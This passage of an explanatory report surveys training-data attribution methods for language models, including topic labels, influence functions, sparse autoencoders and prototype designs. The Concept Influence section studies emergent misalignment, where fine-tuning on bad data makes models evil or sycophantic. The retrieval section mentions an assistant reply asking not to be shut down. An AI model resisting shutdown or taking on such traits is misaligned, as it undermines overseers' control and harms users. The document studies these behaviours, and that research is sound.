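| Original proportions | 51.6% |
| Adjusted by unnamed cluster | 53.2% |
| Adjusted by format | 53.4% |
| Adjusted by topic | 53.7% |
| Adjusted by topic and format | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu's quality filter | 54.2% |
| FineWeb-Edu's quality filter, adjusted by topic and format | 56.2% |

This evidence comes from an intervention, in which changing the proportions of the groups changed what the models could do. However, the unnamed clusters helped almost as much as the topics, so the improvement did not depend on the names, but the names let people describe what had changed. For MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the predicted mixture contained much more science and academic writing. For HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday situations, it contained more tutorials and more pages about hobbies and fashion.

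The categories also help explain what a quality filter does. When the researchers copied only the mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's filter produces, they kept up to 84 percent of the filter's benefit. Much of what this filter scores as quality seems to be certain topics and formats. The same experiment worked considerably worse with another filter, so that filter must select for something the categories miss.

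*Essential-Web v1.0* gives each document more detailed labels in twelve categories, including a subject code like those used in libraries, the level of education expected of the reader, the depth of reasoning and the technical correctness of the text. One category records whether text seems to be missing because of a crawling or extraction fault, which could help an investigator tell whether the model saw an incomplete page.

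A model with half a billion parameters labelled all 23.6 billion documents. This took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or roughly a week on 512 GPUs. A researcher can then use the labels to select, for example, chemistry pages with careful reasoning, by writing a query that takes less than 15 minutes to write. Models trained on such selections did 9 to 25 percent better than models trained on the best existing web datasets for code, medicine, and science and engineering, but 8 percent worse for mathematics.

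The labels are still a model's predictions. The small model's labels matched those of other annotators almost as well as the labels from the larger model it had learned from, but agreement does not prove that a page marked technically correct is correct. Neither set of labels restores provenance. The tomato thread gains a topic and a format, but there is still no record of who wrote the joke about beer.

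### Reporting influence by group

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, used WebOrganizer's labels to trace abilities in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The 24 topics and 24 formats combine into 576 groups. The researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each group, about 5.7 million in total, and scored each document's influence on benchmark questions with TrackStar. A group's score for a benchmark is the average over its documents and the benchmark's questions:

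s(group) = (1/|D|) · Σ (1/|Q|) · Σ s(z, q)

The outer sum runs over the documents z in the group's sample D, and the inner sum runs over the questions q in the benchmark Q. Summing over a group of documents addresses one of the main problems with measuring influence in web text, which is that scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret.

The project used four benchmarks to separate the subject from the type of ability. Two tested reasoning, one about social situations and one about science. The other two tested knowledge of social science and of STEM subjects (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). The influential groups differed between the social and STEM benchmarks, and more sharply for reasoning than for knowledge. According to *Capabilibara*, the project's website, social reasoning depends strongly on informal discussions, personal essays and questions with answers,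 while STEM abilities depend more on technical manuals and academic papers. But some long documentation also had a high influence on social reasoning.

Because the team took equal samples from each group, a group's score describes its typical document, not its total contribution. Suppose one group has an average score of 2 and a million documents in the corpus, and another has an average of 0.5 and 20 million documents. The first ranks higher, but the second's scores add up to five times as much. Averages can also hide documents with strong effects in opposite directions, as happened with families of arithmetic text in the *MathaMAGICal* experiments. About 13 percent of the corpus is missing from this map because WebOrganizer's categories do not suit code, mathematics collections or reference works.

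Matlin and colleagues tested the influence scores by unlearning, which means training the finished model further so that it loses what it learned from chosen text. Unlearning high-influence text about literature lowered the model's social reasoning score more than unlearning randomly chosen text from the same topic. This intervention gives partial evidence, which supports the influence scores more than the topic label. If the topic "Literature" were the whole explanation, unlearning random text about literature should have lowered the social reasoning score about as much.

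Unlearning is also a weaker test than retraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, by several of the same researchers, warns that a suppressed ability can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge. It recommends using unlearning to screen candidates and then retraining to test them.

A later abstract on the website of MATS, a research programme that supported the project, reports results for two more models trained on other open corpora. Unlearning again selectively damaged the intended ability, but the map of influential groups was different for each model. A developer therefore can't use the Olmo 3 map to explain another model, even though the categories are the same.

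### Naming parts of a trained model

The internal activity of a language model is a long list of numbers at each layer, and nobody chose what any of them should mean. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites this activity as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Researchers train it after the main model is finished. If h is the activity at one layer for one token, the autoencoder calculates

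f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

and adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss makes the reconstruction ĥ resemble the original activity, and the second, weighted by λ, pushes most entries of f to zero. Each entry of f is called a feature and corresponds to a direction in the model's activity. One early autoencoder turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones that responded to DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

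The features are unnamed, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which each feature is most active and suggests a name. In the terms of the five claims, the name is a proposed explanation. Researchers can test it by changing the feature and observing the effect on the output, but this shows only what the feature does in the finished model and doesn't identify the training data that produced it.

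Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because they believed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. For a layer of 512 neurons, one person rated the autoencoder's features as much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which.

If a model's neurons turned out to be readable enough, investigators could name them without first training an autoencoder, whose reconstruction loses some information. They would still need another method to connect a named neuron with training text.

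### From a concept to training data

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, combine named concepts with influence functions. An ordinary influence function asks which training examples made one particular reply more likely, so its results can depend on incidental words in that reply. Someone who wants to know why a model gives cruel advice is interested in cruelty, which one reply may express badly. Kowal and colleagues therefore replace the reply with the activity of a concept:

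q(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here a(x, θ) is the model's internal activity at one layer on a test input x, and v is the direction that represents the concept. This direction can be a feature from a sparse autoencoder or one that researchers have linked to a trait, such as an "evil" persona. The rest of the influence function stays the same.

They also derive approximations that take less compute. The simplest, Vector Filter, leaves out the gradients and the curvature and scores a training example z by v · a(z), which measures how strongly the example expresses the concept. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with this method and about 20 minutes with Concept Influence or an ordinary influence function, not counting the time to prepare the curvature.

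The main tests concerned emergent misalignment, an effect in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers used four datasets, each half harmless and half bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mistakes in arithmetic problems. They fine-tuned two open models, ranked the examples by influence on a trait, removed some of them and fine-tuned again. Another language model then rated how evil or sycophantic the answers were.

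Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training only on the top 10 to 20 percent sometimes produced a more evil model than training on the full dataset. Vector Filter was competitive on medical advice and opinions, but it sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes. One likely reason is that a wrong calculation does not resemble evil behaviour, even if training on it makes the model behave worse.

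Kowal and colleagues then grouped the training examples by feature to describe what the influential ones had in common. One test reply gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. With an ordinary influence function, the top groups had names such as "legal terms" and "tax relief". With Concept Influence, they concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The second list is much easier to relate to the behaviour, but the features came from an autoencoder for a different model, one of Google's Gemma models. The groups therefore reflect Gemma's activity and may not match the distinctions that the fine-tuned model learned. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* likewise warns that groupings in general can suggest hypotheses, but that naming a group does not confirm an explanation.

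Results on an ordinary dataset were more mixed. The researchers fine-tuned a model on English conversations from OpenAssistant, a dataset written by volunteers in which 2 to 3 percent of the content is toxic. Training on all of the data raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 percent that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the best result, with the same instruction score and an evil score of 0.8. Concept Influence was slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the researchers kept very little data, and better when they kept more than 10 percent.

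Because the experiments involved retraining, they are good evidence that the selected examples matter. However, they all used fine-tuning data, and someone had to suspect the trait before looking for its sources. Pretraining on a web corpus would be a much harder test.

### From a circuit to training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied pretraining, though only in small models. They looked for the text that forms an induction head, a component that continues repeated sequences. If "Zorald Pfaff" appears in a document and "Zorald" appears again later, an induction head raises the probability that "Pfaff" comes next. Researchers think such heads help a model learn from examples in its prompt.

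The method limits the influence function to the head's own parameters, marked here by s:

I(z, q) = −∇ₛq(θ)ᵀ · Hₛ⁻¹ · ∇ₛℓ(z, θ)

The query q measures how well the head performs its function. Chen and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. They scored all the text from the part of training in which the heads form, because scoring the whole corpus would have taken too much computation. They then repeated that part of training, either removing the influence of the highest-scoring samples (at most 10 percent of the total) or adding extra copies of them. Removing their influence delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect.

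Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". The repetition may explain their influence, since a head that copies repeated sequences should benefit from it. The researchers had a language model describe the patterns in 2,000 influential samples and write programs that generated new text of the same kind. Adding this text raised the score for induction heads by about 10 to 16 percent in models of all four sizes. For the largest model, patterns found with the smallest model worked better than patterns found with the largest model itself.

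The experiments also provide some evidence that induction heads help models use earlier text to predict later text. The models became worse at this when the researchers slowed the formation of induction heads, and better when they strengthened the heads. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something else could have influenced both the heads and this ability.

Yet the same experiments show the limits of tracing a cause to particular documents. Models trained with and without the influential samples eventually reached similar scores. The induction heads continued to develop even when the researchers ignored 95 percent of the samples, and influential text from one stage of training could replace text from another. Repetitive samples such as XML files helped cause the heads and controlled how quickly they formed, but these samples were not necessary, because much of the rest of the corpus could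 also produce the heads.

Chen and colleagues also applied the method to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Retraining would have taken too much computation, so they inspected only the top samples. For models of that size, the method gives estimates of contribution and plausible explanations, but they tested neither.

### Keeping sources separate during training

Developers can also make sources easier to trace before training begins. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) discusses two such approaches alongside its own.

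Source-aware training, which Khalifa and colleagues proposed in 2024, teaches a model to associate information with identifiers for the documents that contained it, so that the model can cite a document from its training data. This restores some of the provenance that web corpora lose. But the citation is a prediction and can be wrong, and even a correct one identifies only text that supports the output. The developer would need to retrain the model without that text to find out whether it also helped cause the output.

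The other approach gives each source its own part of the model. In FlexOlmo, a design from Ai2, data owners train separate modules, called experts, on their own collections, and the model combines them. Users can leave out an expert and compare the answers with and without it. If a newspaper trained one expert and no other part of the model learned from its articles, switching off that expert gives roughly the model that would have existed without the newspaper's data, without any retraining.

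This tests causes directly, but only for sources that someone separated in advance. It can show that the newspaper's archive mattered, but not which article did. Switching off the newspaper's expert also will not remove the influence of any quotes from the newspaper in the public web text used to train the shared part of the model. For an ordinary web corpus with millions of sites, a developer would first have to decide which sources get their own expert.

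### Predictions built from prototypes

Ley and colleagues change the model's last step instead. Their design, called PRISM, contains a bank of prototypes, which are learned directions that training pulls towards groups of similar passages. For each prediction, the model finds the prototypes most similar to its current internal activity and expresses that activity as a weighted sum of them, plus a remainder r:

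token scores = W · r + Σ aᵢ · (W · pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its weight, and W is the table that turns internal activity into a score for every possible next token. Because the contributions add together, anyone can see exactly how much each prototype raised or lowered a token's score.

In one example, a model trained on children's stories had to continue the sentence "Timmy learned that even if something breaks, it can be fixed with a little". A prototype for common phrases raised the score of "bit", another for practical actions raised "help", and a third raised "love" and "care". The researchers could retrieve the training passages that activated each prototype. A language model named each prototype based on those passages and the tokens that the prototype made more likely.

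In the largest version of the design, with about 1.6 billion parameters, the prototypes increased the parameter count by only 1.7 percent and slowed training by less than 3 percent. When trained on one corpus, this model matched an ordinary model's average benchmark accuracy of about 49 percent, but when trained on another, it was 2.4 points behind after the same amount of training. But developers cannot easily add the design to existing chatbots. When Ley and colleagues attached prototypes to a model that had already been trained, the prototypes stayed much further from real training passages than prototypes trained with the model from the start.

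From 16,384 prototypes, Ley and colleagues picked out 86 that favoured sexual vocabulary and suppressed them while the model wrote. The average rating for sexual content, on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.67 to 0.15, with almost no change in text quality. The prototypes therefore contributed to the sexual content in the finished model's writing. They describe the intervention as effectively removing the impact of subsets of the data, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The passages near a prototype are similar to it, but other text may have shaped it or the earlier layers that activate it.

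They also use the prototypes to estimate influence on the output. On a small model, this was about 470 times faster per query than EK-FAC, and the two methods' rankings overlapped substantially. The overlap is weak evidence of accuracy, since EK-FAC did no better than chance in one of the stricter retraining tests on a language model. PRISM gives an exact account of the last step of each prediction and readable leads about the data behind it, but those leads are still untested. Ley and colleagues name further retraining studies as an important next step.

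### Retrieval at answering time

Many chatbots already show sources through retrieval, which does not search the training data. When the user asks a question, a program searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the model's input. The model can then cite these documents in its answer, whereas OLMoTrace searches only after the answer is finished.

It is easy to test whether a retrieved document influenced an answer, because the model does not need retraining. Suppose a chatbot cites a gardening page for its advice to water tomatoes twice a week. An investigator can change "twice" to "three times" on that page and ask again. If the answer changes too, the page influenced it. If the answer is still "twice", the chatbot may have relied on its training or on another retrieved page, and the cited page may have supported the answer without influencing it. Retrieved documents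 also usually come with an address that a user can check.

The test can't show what training contributes to an answer. Training determines how the chatbot interprets the question, which retrieved passages it relies on and whether it adds a warning about overwatering, so two chatbots can receive the same page and give different advice. Some behaviour has no retrieved source, such as the reply in which an assistant asked not to be shut down. To find the source of such behaviour, an investigator still has to go back to the training data.

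## Separating lack of structure from size, training method and secrecy

A web corpus differs from a typical labelled dataset in much more than structure. It has far more examples, and outsiders usually can't see it. The model trained on it is larger, learns mainly by next-token prediction, processes much of the text only once, and then goes through further training stages. Any of these differences could make outputs harder to trace, so a fair test would change one and hold the rest fixed.

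Andrew Ng's letter *Structured and Unstructured Data* treats size and structure as separate properties of a machine-learning project. Whether the data is structured or unstructured, one engineer can check every example in a dataset of fewer than 1,000, but not in one of more than 100,000. Ng also points out that people find text and images easier to interpret than transaction records. A reviewer can see that a photograph has the wrong label but may learn little from a row of purchases, so unstructured examples are easier to account for in this respect.

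### Failures on small labelled datasets

If missing structure were the main obstacle, influence functions should work well on small, tidy datasets. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) provide a test in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, although they were studying network design. They began with Iris, a table of 150 flowers with four measurements and a species label for each, and used a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They removed influential flowers one at a time, continued training from the finished parameters, and compared the actual changes in loss with those predicted by influence functions.

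For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it.

The next experiments used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss, based on the 40 most influential training images. All these networks used weight decay.

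| Network, from shallowest to deepest | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Every network tested on both datasets did worse on the MNIST digits, although they are simpler pictures with fewer wrong labels. Basu and colleagues suggest that the networks had more spare capacity when trained on digits. The choice of test image also mattered. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.09 when the researchers used an image with a typical loss.

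Researchers disagree about how to interpret these results. Bae and colleagues replied that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), a small adjustment to the finished model, rather than the effect of retraining. For five networks on MNIST, the rank correlation of influence estimates was between −0.08 and 0.12 with retraining from scratch, and between 0.52 and 0.99 with the PBRF. They also found no strong link between a network's depth and the size of the errors.

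Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, attributed the poor results to the test used to check influence estimates. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no significant effect of width or depth, so part of the original pattern may have been chance. On MNIST, the correlation between predicted and actual changes did fall sharply in larger networks. But when they continued training after removing a digit, the test loss fluctuated instead of settling. The model had probably moved to a different solution, which would make it a poor standard for judging the estimate. Rank correlation can also mislead, since it was about 0.85 in two of their cases, but the predicted changes followed the actual ones closely in only one.

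*Distributional Training Data Attribution* later derived influence functions from the way results vary across training runs, without assuming that the loss curves upwards in every direction. This answers one theoretical objection to using influence functions on neural networks, but it doesn't mean they can predict how a single retrained model will behave.

Basu and colleagues used labelled data in all their experiments, so missing labels cannot explain the failures they found. The experiments do not show whether the estimates would have been even worse without labels.

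### More examples and larger models

Epifano and colleagues point out that removing one of n examples changes the weights in the average loss by 1/n. This change shrinks as the dataset grows, whether or not the examples are labelled. It is about 0.007 for Iris and 0.00002 for MNIST, and would be about 0.000000003 for the 365 million passages of C4 that TrackStar searched.

Basu and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet, which is fully labelled. They removed single photographs, continued training for two more passes through the data, and found correlations below 0.15 between the actual and predicted changes. When they trained for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of their two test images still fell by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one photograph in 1.2 million. They suggest measuring the influence of groups of photographs instead.

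Sindlinger and colleagues varied the amount of text from one source, Common Corpus, between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. With less text, considerably more of the sentences ranked highest for reflexives such as "himself" contained a reflexive. The amount of text made only a modest difference for the other three grammatical patterns. They also used a larger model for the largest amounts of text, so model size may explain some of the change for reflexives.

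Model size is easier to study because researchers can train models of different sizes on the same sources. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten kinds of data and measured each model's loss on six test sets. Six of the ten kinds of data came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods chose the other four.

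Training data that lowered the loss of the 760-million-parameter model generally also lowered the loss of a 57-million-parameter model, which used 1/175 as much computation. On some tasks this held even when the small model's answers were no better than guessing. The smallest model, which used 1/370 as much computation, was a less reliable guide on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Larger models also trained on more text, so the comparison varies model size and the amount of training text together.

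Khaddaj and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers, using influence scores from small networks to predict how the largest one would respond to changes in its training data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.21 with influence scores from the largest network and 0.19 with those from networks 1,000 times smaller. Both figures are low for a labelled dataset, which the researchers attribute to limits of current estimation methods and random variation between training runs.

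These results suggest that, within this range, a change in training data affects smaller and larger models in much the same way, and that size mainly increases the computation needed to calculate influence. However, the language-model results concern whole datasets, not single documents. They also cover models only up to 760 million parameters, just below the range in which Grosse and colleagues found that influential passages became more abstract as models grew.

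### Training objective, repetition and stages

Next-token prediction needs no labels, so the effect of the objective is hard to separate from the effect of having no labels. Bae and colleagues came close to separating them with handwritten digits. They trained both classifiers and an autoencoder, a network that needs no labels because it learns to compress and reconstruct each image. Warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the gap between influence functions and retraining in both cases. In their small language model, non-convergence contributed most, probably because they stopped training early to prevent overfitting.

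MAGIC, a more accurate method, gives stronger evidence. Ilyas and Engstrom also tested it on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, where its LDS was close to 1, as it was for labelled photographs and for instructions with answers. A lack of labels therefore doesn't by itself prevent accurate measurement. However, Wikipedia is much tidier than a raw crawl, and fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining.

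Repeating training examples could also matter. Training on a labelled image collection often involves hundreds of passes through the data, while a web token appears in Ai2's Dolma 3 mix about 0.5 times on average. Bae and colleagues found that more passes reduced the error from unfinished training in a small digit classifier. But more passes also mean more training steps, and Deng and colleagues found that methods that follow the course of training accumulate errors with each step. Repetition may therefore make the classical formula more accurate and these newer methods less accurate. Neither study separated repetition from the length of training, which would require comparing many passes over a small dataset with one pass over a much larger dataset of the same kind.

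When a model is trained in stages, an earlier stage can affect how well it learns in a later one, and labels on the data do not show how. *MathaMAGICal* describes an experiment in which researchers trained one small model on code and another on web text, with no arithmetic in either, then gave both the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model trained first on code solved 130 of the 200 test problems, and the one trained first on web text solved 26. Influence scores within the arithmetic stage were almost perfect for both models, with LDS values of 0.995 and 0.996. Those scores identify the arithmetic text that mattered, but not what the first model had learned from code that made arithmetic easier to learn.

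The result for instructions with answers has the same limit, because MAGIC covered Gemma-2B's fine-tuning but not its pretraining. Even a perfectly labelled set of reinforcement learning tasks would not include the text that the model generates and learns from.

### Tables with an opaque model

A schema isn't enough to make a model easy to explain. Bae and colleagues found that influence functions accurately predicted the results of retraining for logistic regression on two medical tables, but predicted them poorly for neural networks on tables about concrete and energy, even though those tables had named columns. The comparison between the two kinds of model is imperfect because the tables and tasks also differed.

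Tabular foundation models are a stronger case. The best known, TabPFN, is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how a program repeatedly generates artificial tables according to rules its developers designed, and the network learns to predict the labels of rows held out from each table. A bank could give the trained model its past loans and some new applications, and the model would predict the outcomes of the new applications without changing its parameters.

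These models are in use today. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applies versions 3 and 3.5 of TabPFN. TabPFN made predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) cites several other models of this kind, including Google's TabFM.

Every table that TabPFN learns from has columns and labels, and its developers know exactly which program produced it. Yet Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, describe the model as a black box that is replacing more transparent methods. They tested what is readable inside version 2 by giving it tables in which the answer followed a simple formula:

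z = αx + βy

They then trained a probe, a small model that predicts α and β from TabPFN's internal activity. The probe did poorly when each pair of values had its own table, which suggests that TabPFN represents the same quantity differently for each table. The probe did well when they merged the tables and added a column indicating which pair applied, but it may have distinguished the pairs by some other sign instead of reading the numbers.

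With another formula, z = a · b + c, a probe could read the product a · b in the middle layers, so the model contains some interpretable steps. But a bank using it could not show an applicant a fixed rule like the "10 points per missed payment" in a simple loan formula.

In TabPFN, the bank's loans are part of the input, so an analyst can measure the effect of any one loan on a prediction by deleting its row and running the model again. To measure the effect of one artificial table on the same prediction, the analyst would have to repeat the model's original training without that table. The artificial tables have better labels and provenance than the bank's loans, but their influence is much harder to measure because they were used in training.

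### Raw text that anyone can inspect

Secrecy doesn't depend on structure. Open corpora such as Common Corpus consist largely of unstructured text, but outsiders can read and search all of it. A bank's loan table, by contrast, is structured but private.

Because Common Corpus is public, Sindlinger and colleagues could analyse the grammar of 10 billion tokens of it, remove chosen sentences and retrain their models. They chose properties they expected to depend on specific examples, but influence methods still had trouble finding the relevant sentences. This is partly because models also learn from indirect evidence, whether or not the corpus is public.

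The main *MathaMAGICal* experiment had even better records, with a known family for every block of arithmetic, but its full-run influence scores were not reliably better than chance. Secrecy prevents outsiders from running such tests on the strongest models, but it cannot explain why the tests give poor results when researchers have all the data.

### Perfect labels or web-scale labels

Two imaginary datasets help separate the causes. One is a web corpus in which every document has perfect labels for its topic and any task it could teach. The other is a labelled dataset as large as a web corpus. Neither exists, so the entries in this table are inferred from the experiments.

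| Difficulty | Web corpus with perfect labels | Labelled dataset at web size |
|---|---|---|
| Computing a gradient for every example | Remains | Appears |
| Tiny effect of any one example | Remains | Appears |
| Errors that build up over long training | Remain | Grow if training is longer |
| Rankings that change with the random seed | Remain | Remain |
| Many examples that teach the same thing | Remain, but are easier to group | Probably increase |
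| Finding examples worth inspecting | Much easier | Harder, as categories become huge |
| No right answer to compare with | Remains for open-ended replies | Does not arise |
| Unknown authors and sources | Remain unless someone records them | Depends on the records |
| Pixels and words without a fixed meaning | Remain | Remain, except in tables |
| Data that the owner keeps secret | Remain | Remain |

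Labels are most useful for finding and reading examples, and even this benefit shrinks as a dataset grows. An investigator can look through the roughly 1,300 cheetah photographs in ImageNet's contest subset in an afternoon. After removing duplicates, Ai2 had 9.7 billion documents in its web collection. If that many photographs were split evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, each would have about 9.7 million, and looking at every cheetah at one per second would take 112 days without a break.

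No published experiment appears to properly isolate the effect of labels on the accuracy of influence scores. Such an experiment would train the same network on the same examples for the same number of steps, with and without labels, and then use retraining to compare the accuracy of the two sets of scores. Bae and colleagues' work on images of digits comes closest, but their autoencoder and classifiers differed in design, and some of the classifiers trained on only a tenth of the images.

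No one seems to have run a controlled test of the schema's effect either. Researchers could rewrite each row of a loan table as a sentence, such as "A borrower who earned 40,000 and missed three payments defaulted", and train identical networks on the table and the sentences. The effect of selecting data is harder to isolate, because choosing different examples changes what the model learns as well as how easily anyone can trace it.

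Provenance records don't require such an experiment if they stay outside the training text. The model trains on the same tokens with or without them, so each document has the same influence. The same is true of topic labels that researchers add after training.
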